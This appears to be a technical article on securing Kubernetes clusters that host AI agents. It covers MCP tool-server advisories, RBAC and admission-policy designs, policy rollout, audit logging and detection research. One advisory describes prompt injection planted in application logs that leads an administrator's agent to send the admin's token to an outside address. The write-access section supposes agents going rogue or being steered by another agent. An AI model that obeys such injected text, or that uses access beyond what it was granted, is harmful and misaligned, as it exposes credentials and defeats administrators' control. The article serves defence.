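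Three advisories from 2026 concern mcp-server-kubernetes, an open-source tool server:

| Flaw | Published | What went wrong | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-46519 | 21 May | Read-only settings hid the other tools but did not block calls to them | 3.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-47250 | 11 June | A general-purpose tool passed on options without checking them | 3.7.0 |
| CVE-2026-61459 | 10 July | More specific tools did not check names and types properly | 3.9.0 |

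The second flaw lets an attacker steal credentials through prompt injection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47250* (2026), a developer with permission to deploy pods could plant instructions in an application's log. If an administrator's agent read the log and followed those instructions, the tool server would send the administrator's token to an outside address.

Its severity score of 6.1 seems too low for a cluster where agents read logs all day. The score is based on a complex attack that needs a person's involvement and has no effect on the cluster's integrity. But an agent that checks logs on a schedule needs nobody to start it, and whoever has the token can use all of the administrator's permissions. OSV's *CVE-2026-61459* (2026) gives the third flaw, which could expose the same credential, a score of 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system. California's cybersecurity centre,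 Cal-CSIC, also warned about that flaw in *Critical Argument Injection Vulnerability Contained Within MCP Server Kubernetes*.

The first flaw matters most for the design of permissions. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) calls the server's access control "effectively cosmetic". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1619* (2026) describes much the same problem in mcp-kubernetes-server, an unrelated project with a similar name, whose settings for blocking writes and deletions checked only the beginning of a command. In both cases, an agent could still have been able to write after an administrator had chosen read-only operation. An account with only read permissions would have made both flaws nearly harmless.

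Gateways in front of tool servers can also have security flaws. In Kuadrant's MCP Gateway, one type of request skipped the check on the caller's session, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kuadrant/Mcp-Gateway package*. The only protection on that route was a shared value whose default was in the public source code.

Attackers have mostly exploited a simpler weakness, which is software that doesn't require a login. Microsoft (2026) found that the official installation package for Mage AI, a data pipeline platform, exposed it to the internet without a login. Anyone who opened its web page could run commands with what amounted to administrator rights on the cluster. Attackers exploited this before the project turned on authentication by default. kagent, a framework for running agents on Kubernetes, isn't exposed to the internet by default, but it also doesn't require a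 login. Anyone who can connect to it can ask its agents to start privileged pods or reveal stored keys, so on an open pod network an attacker may need only one compromised pod to do the same.

Microsoft also estimates that 15% of remote MCP servers let anyone reach sensitive internal data or operations. The figure comes from Microsoft's cloud security product and may not hold for other clusters.

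### Permissions for an agent that operates a cluster

Each agent should have its own service account. If an agent borrows an administrator's login, it has all of that person's permissions, and the audit log can't show whether the agent or the administrator made a request. With separate accounts, the administrator can also shut off one agent without affecting the others.

The account should start with read access to the types it needs for diagnosis:

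```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: agent-diagnosis   # grant with a RoleBinding per namespace
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps", "batch"]
  resources: ["deployments", "jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["trainer.kubeflow.org"]
  resources: ["trainjobs"]
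  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The agent's role leaves out Secrets. It also leaves out ConfigMaps, because people sometimes store passwords in them. The agent can still see passwords that programs print in logs or users type into pod settings. A custom role is safer here than Kubernetes' built-in `view` role, because an extension can add permissions to `view` through aggregation. Some permissions that look read-only allow more than reading, such as access to `nodes/proxy`, which can let its holder run commands in pods.

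An agent with this role can still fix problems by proposing changes. Many teams keep their cluster's configuration in a source code repository, and a controller applies whatever they merge. The agent opens a pull request, a person reviews it, and the controller applies the change once it is merged. The agent needs no write permission on the cluster, but it must not be able to approve its own request or change what the build system runs. The build system should generate any preview of the change, because the API server requires full write permission even for a simulated request.

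InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* recommends running each agent as a separate Job with short-lived, single-purpose credentials from Vault, a program that issues and stores secrets. The agent's permissions remain after a token expires, because RBAC bindings have no end date. If an agent gets extra rights for one task, something has to delete the binding afterwards.

If an agent does need to write, RBAC and admission rules should set the limits. An instruction such as "never delete anything" in the agent's prompt is worth including, but hostile text may override it. Suppose an agent may adjust the number of copies of one model server. RBAC can grant `patch` on `deployments/scale` for that Deployment alone, which doesn't allow it to change the image or any other pod setting. An admission policy can then limit the number:

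```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-scaling   # also needs a binding
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["deployments/scale"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: scaling-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
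      "system:serviceaccount:agents:scaler"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.?replicas.orValue(0) >= 2 &&
      object.spec.?replicas.orValue(0) <= 8
    message: "This agent may set 2 to 8 copies."
```

An attacker who takes full control of the agent can only make the service somewhat slower or more expensive. Kubernetes' ordinary autoscaler may be the better choice for a job this narrow.

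Martin also suggests making the model answer in a fixed format and checking the values with ordinary code. For the scaling agent, the answer could be a single number. This blocks many bad requests, but a number can pass the check and still be wrong.

### Should agents have write access to live clusters?

People who favour giving agents write access mainly want faster repairs. An agent can act while reviewers are asleep, but requiring approval removes most of that advantage. Reviewers also get tired, and after approving dozens of sensible changes in a day, they may approve the next one without reading it. InfoQ's article describes an approach it presents as tested in production, in which an agent moves through four phases, from shadow mode, where it only recommends actions, to autonomous operation.

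One argument against giving agents write access is prompt injection, which Martin calls extremely hard to solve. He compares an agent with write access to an additional engineer on the operations team, and argues that its owners must assume it may go rogue or come under another agent's control. Even when an agent's diagnosis is plausible, its repair may be unsafe. The tool server flaws are further evidence against write access, since safeguards outside the API server failed repeatedly within two months.

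The July 2026 intrusion supports both sides. It showed how much agents can do with excessive permissions. But the attackers had administrator access for more than a day before anyone responded. A defensive agent allowed to cut off a pod's network could have acted within minutes.

There is little evidence for or against giving agents write access. The advisories show that attacks are possible but not how often agents with write access cause harm, and the case in favour rests largely on practitioners' experience. A trial in shadow mode, where the agent recommends actions but can't take them, is weaker evidence than it appears. If none of an agent's 200 recommendations is harmful, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At 20 actions a day, that is one harmful action every three or four days. The trial also reveals little about deliberate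 attacks, because an attacker can wait until the agent has permission to act.

Giving an agent write access is reasonable for actions that RBAC and admission rules can describe exactly, that somebody can easily reverse, and whose worst permitted outcome is tolerable. Changing a workload's number of replicas within a set range qualifies, as does isolating a suspicious pod in a namespace where a brief outage does little harm. Creating pods, reading Secrets, and changing roles or admission rules do not qualify, because each can give the agent, or whoever is steering it, more access than the administrator meant to grant.

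## Testing the rules and detecting misuse

A new admission rule or network policy can stop legitimate work on the day it takes effect. If jobs fail for thirty research groups on the same morning, the platform team will probably have to withdraw the rule. Introducing it in stages prevents most of these failures, and the preparation also produces tests that the team can later use to check whether the rule still works.

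### From sample objects to enforcement

Teams can first test a rule on sample files, some that it should accept and some that it should refuse. Kyverno and Gatekeeper have command-line tools for this, and teams can try a built-in policy on a test cluster. The samples that the rule should refuse matter most, because users won't complain about a rule that accepts everything. For the training-job rule, these samples should include a job with two worker types, only one of which breaks the rule, and a pod whose only privileged container is an init container.

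The next stage is to run the rule on the real cluster without refusing anything. For Pod Security Admission, this command shows what a stricter level would do:

```sh
# Changes nothing, but lists pods that break "baseline"
kubectl label --dry-run=server --overwrite namespace vision \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=baseline
```

When a namespace's Pod Security level changes, the API server tests every existing pod in it against the new level and returns the violations as warnings, according to Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels*. To test a built-in CEL policy, the administrator sets `validationActions: ["Warn", "Audit"]` in the binding. Warnings go to the client that sent the request, which for most pods is a controller, so researchers will miss many of them and the audit log is the better source.

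Someone then has to sort the violations into unsafe settings that the owner can change, workloads that need the prohibited setting, and mistakes in the rule. A workload that needs the setting gets an exception, which should name an owner, a reason and an end date. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* advises administrators to document the needs of such workloads and look for ways to restrict them further.

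End dates for exceptions work best when software enforces them. Kyverno's sample policy *Expiration for PolicyExceptions* has each exception deleted after four hours, though administrators can lengthen this period. It uses the older `ClusterPolicy` type, so it should be rebuilt with the newer types for new installations. When an exception ends, running pods continue, but the API server rejects their replacements. Setting the exception to end on a weekday morning gives its owner a chance to notice the rejections.

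### A rollout with 1,000 objects

Suppose a platform team writes a Kyverno rule for 12 team namespaces. The rule forbids privileged containers, use of the node's network or shared memory, and unapproved service accounts. A background scan checks 1,000 objects and reports one violation in each of 80 of them.

| Cause | Objects | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks from one shared template use the node's shared memory | 31 | Fix the template |
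| Training jobs from five projects use privileged mode to get GPUs | 21 | Fix the jobs, which can request GPUs as a resource |
| Training jobs use the node's network for RDMA | 12 | Grant exceptions until 31 March |
| Jobs use a legitimate service account that the rule's author forgot to list | 16 | Treat as false alarms and correct the rule |

Six changes, one to the template and one in each project, fix 52 of the objects. If the team had enforced the rule on the first day, the author's mistake would have caused one in five of the affected workloads to fail at its next restart.

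Six of the 12 namespaces have no violations, so the team enforces the corrected rule there in the second week. In the other six, a new scan finds only the 12 objects with exceptions. The team still waits to enforce the rule in those namespaces, because a scan can't find jobs that don't exist yet. In the third week, a monthly evaluation job creates four more pods that break the rule, and its owner fixes them. The job runs without violations a month later, and the team enforces the rule everywhere in the eighth week.

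It is reasonable to enforce the rule once the regular work has completed a full cycle without an unexplained violation, every exception has an owner and an end date, and the rule still rejects the samples that should fail. The 920 objects that passed the first scan are weak evidence that the rule rejects what it should, since some of them may contain settings it should have caught.

The team should rerun all the samples after each upgrade of Kubernetes, the policy engine or a machine-learning operator, because a renamed field can silently disable a rule.

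### Acceptance checks

Sample objects test only the rule itself, while acceptance checks test the running cluster, including the bindings, the network plugin and the people on duty. Each acceptance check needs a matching request that should succeed, because a refusal or timeout may have an unrelated cause.

| Check on the team's own cluster | Expected result | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
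| As Ines, create an object that refers to a dummy Secret in `speech` | The API server refuses it with the rule's message | The same object with a Secret in `vision` |
| Create a privileged pod in `vision` | The API server refuses it | The same pod without the privileged setting |
| Submit a training job that asks for privileged pods | The API server refuses the job, or no pods appear and the job's events give the reason | An ordinary training job |
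| Connect from a test pod in `vision` to a test service in `speech` | The connection fails | A connection from `speech` to the same service, and one from `vision` to the model store |
| Stop the policy engine and create an ordinary pod | With `Fail`, the API server refuses the pod; with `Ignore`, it admits the pod and the fail-open metric rises | New pods in excluded namespaces |
| Create a ClusterRoleBinding that grants an empty role | An alert reaches the person on duty within the agreed time | A routine change in one namespace, without an alert |

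The first two checks don't have to create anything. A server-side dry run goes through authorisation and admission, but the API server doesn't store the result:

```sh
# Needs permission to impersonate Ines
kubectl create --dry-run=server \
  --as ines --as-group vision-trainers \
  -f checks/reference-to-speech.yaml
```

A dry run can't test a check inside the controller, because the controller never receives the object. Testing such a check requires a real object and a dummy Secret, preferably in a test cluster.

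The tester should also run the webhook check on a test cluster or during a quiet hour. If the engine deletes its webhook configuration as it shuts down, the check won't show what would happen after a crash, so the tester should confirm that the configuration is still there. If Pod Security Admission or a built-in policy also bans privileged pods, the cluster should still refuse one while the engine is down.

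### What scanners and compliance scores leave out

Many organisations rely on a scanner that reads configuration files and reports known mistakes. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (Zhang, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested eight free scanners on 719 defects that developers of open-source projects had found and repaired. The scanners covered about half of the paper's 15 defect categories. None had rules for the 46 defects in custom resources, the objects that matter most on a machine-learning platform.

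Four of the scanners had rules for access control, but only Checkov correctly identified any of the 76 access-control defects, and it found about 2% of them. The best average precision was 0.28, which would mean that nearly three in four warnings were wrong. The true precision is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues counted a warning as false if it concerned a real weakness that nobody had reported. Counting warnings this way doesn't affect the detection rate.

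A compliance score doesn't show how serious the failures are. A cluster that passes 240 of 250 checks scores 96%, whether the ten failures are missing labels or include a shared account in `system:masters`. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network plugin enforces the policies or that anyone answers alerts at the weekend. It also doesn't show what a controller does with a user's object; finding that out requires analysing the operator's code. Scanners are still worth running because they take little effort to run and catch simple mistakes before installation, but the acceptance checks are better evidence that a control works.

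### What the audit log records and misses

The API server can log who made each request, when, from where, on which object and with what result. It logs nothing until an administrator supplies an audit policy, according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*. The policy is a list of rules, and the first one that matches a request sets the level of detail. `None` logs nothing, `Metadata` leaves out the content, `Request` adds what the caller sent, and `RequestResponse` also adds the reply. The API server doesn't log requests that match no rule, so the list should end with a rule for everything else:

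```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata         # keeps Secret values out of the log
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps"]
- level: Request          # logs a token's lifetime, not the token
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["serviceaccounts/token"]
- level: RequestResponse  # logs the whole changed object
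  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  - group: admissionregistration.k8s.io
- level: Metadata         # everything else
```

The third rule includes the response because a patch request contains only the changes. An administrator may want the same detail for custom resources such as `TrainJob`, since the `Metadata` level doesn't show which Secret or service account a user named, but the log will then contain any access token a researcher typed into a job.

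The API server can write events to a file or send them to another service, which is safer because an intruder who controls the API server's machine could delete the file. By default, however, it sends events in batches from a buffer of 10,000 and drops new ones when the buffer is full. The metric `apiserver_audit_error_total` counts dropped events, and any increase is worth investigating.

Some activity never reaches the audit log because it doesn't pass through the API server. The Kubernetes documentation gives direct requests to the cluster's database and to the kubelet on each node as examples. An intruder with direct access to a kubelet can run commands in every container on its node. Someone who can write to certain directories on a node can also start a *static pod*, which the kubelet runs even if admission control rejects it. Detecting this activity requires monitoring on the nodes,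 and firewall rules for the database and kubelet ports prevent some of it.

The log also doesn't cover connections between pods, commands typed after somebody opens a session in a container, or the use of stolen keys outside the cluster.

### Which events deserve an alert

Most of the log is routine. Franzil, Armani and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness*, installed one common monitoring package and got at least 1,300 log lines. Falco, an open-source detection tool, turned them into 389 lines of its own, none of which described anything malicious. An alert that wakes somebody therefore has to be for something rare:

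| Event | Usual harmless cause | When to alert |
|---|---|---|
| New ClusterRoleBinding | An operator's installation or upgrade | Outside a planned change, or whenever it grants administrator rights or names a broad group |
| Token request for another identity | Nodes requesting tokens for their pods | The requester is not a node, or the client program or token lifetime is unusual |
| Edit to a webhook configuration or admission policy | A policy engine updating its own configuration | A deletion, a new exclusion, a new address, or a change from `Fail` to `Ignore` |
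| Bulk Secret reads | A controller listing Secrets when it starts | An account lists Secrets across namespaces for the first time, or reads many different ones within minutes |

Ignoring all token requests from nodes would be a mistake, because the agents at Hugging Face used a node's credentials to get their tokens. The tokens' 24-hour lifetime would have stood out, since Kubernetes normally requests tokens for about an hour. Alerts on token requests can't detect tokens that an intruder signs with a stolen key.

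Counting reads is not enough to detect misuse of Secrets, because a single list request can return every Secret in the cluster but produces only one log entry. Reading a single object can also expose many keys, and one of the objects the agents read held 136. The most valuable Secrets need their own alert for any read by an unexpected account.

Refused requests also help detect intruders, because an intruder who is guessing produces many of them. The security software company Elastic matched its detection rules to the published stages of the July 2026 intrusion. The rules cover events such as denied requests from service accounts, rapid Secret reads and new privileged pods. Elastic also replayed the attack with mock data based on public reports. This shows which log events correspond to which stage, but not how many of the agents' real actions the rules would have caught or how many false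 alarms they would raise.

No one responded promptly to Hugging Face's alerts, so the events in the table should page someone without waiting for software to group them with related events. Grouping is more useful for the investigation afterwards. Franzil and colleagues trained a model to label log lines by the action that caused them, and it scored about 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Their tool doesn't yet support custom resources, so it can't link a `TrainJob` to what its controller did next.

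### Linking permissions to behaviour: JANUS

Audit logs record requests, and node monitoring records what programs do, but the two records are hard to connect. Node monitoring can show that a process opened an encrypted connection to the API server, but not whether it requested a list of pods or every Secret. *JANUS*, published in November 2026, tries to connect the two records by adding each workload's RBAC permissions to the evidence.

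JANUS first finds high-risk permissions in 13 groups, such as reading Secrets, requesting tokens and changing webhooks. The researchers used each kind of permission in a controlled setting, recorded the resulting process, file and network events, and confirmed what had happened from the audit log. They trained one model on 936 such runs to recognise which patterns of events go with which permission, and a second on harmless activity alone to learn normal behaviour. The second model scores each event by how unusual it is, taking into account any permission that the same process seems to have used within the past second. JANUS then flags processes, files and network addresses with high scores.

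The test data contained 1.6 million events, with labels for 1,535 malicious items and 18,960 harmless ones.

| | With permissions | Without permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items found | 877 (57%) | 873 (57%) |
| Harmless items flagged | 2,332 (12.3%) | 2,722 (14.4%) |
| Share of flagged items that were malicious | 27% | 24% |

Permission data therefore cut false alarms by 14.3% but hardly changed how much JANUS detected. JANUS found 220 malicious items that ORTHRUS, an earlier detector, missed, but 214 of them crossed the threshold only because a new process inherits its parent's score, a feature that doesn't depend on permissions. Another detector, KAIROS, found more of the malicious items (63%) but flagged 19% of the harmless ones.

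These rates are too poor for alerts that page on-call staff. About one item in 13 in the test was malicious, a far higher share than on a normal cluster. If 20 of 20,000 items were malicious and the rates stayed the same, JANUS would find about 11 of them and raise about 2,460 false alarms. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. The scores may be more useful for deciding which processes to examine first after another alert.

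The training and test data covered the same 13 groups of permissions, so performance on other permissions and workloads is unknown. The researchers timed the matching and detection stages separately, so the delay on a live cluster is also unknown. A change to a role or binding can make stored permission evidence out of date.

*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (Silaş and Crăciun, 2026) describes a tool that replays the audit log against an administrator's description of the cluster, rather than learning what is normal. The administrator specifies, in the formal language TLA+, which team owns each namespace and which grants are allowed. In one test, a binding in one team's namespace gave another team's group access by mistake. RBAC allowed the access, so the log contained no refusal, but the tool reported it because the group belonged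 to the wrong team.

The tool detected the violations in all five test scenarios, a much smaller test than the one for JANUS, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. Processing took about 25 milliseconds per relevant event with two or five teams and 70 milliseconds with ten, so a cluster with thirty teams might produce events faster than the tool can check them. The tool also needs the API server to send it audit events, and many managed services don't let customers configure this. It doesn't yet cover network policies.

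The rule-based tool is the better choice for violations that an administrator can state exactly, such as access across teams, because each alert identifies the request that broke a rule. It would still have difficulty detecting a confused deputy, because the log identifies only the controller. Silaş and Crăciun would have to extend their model to connect the controller's request to the object that Ines wrote in order to detect this.
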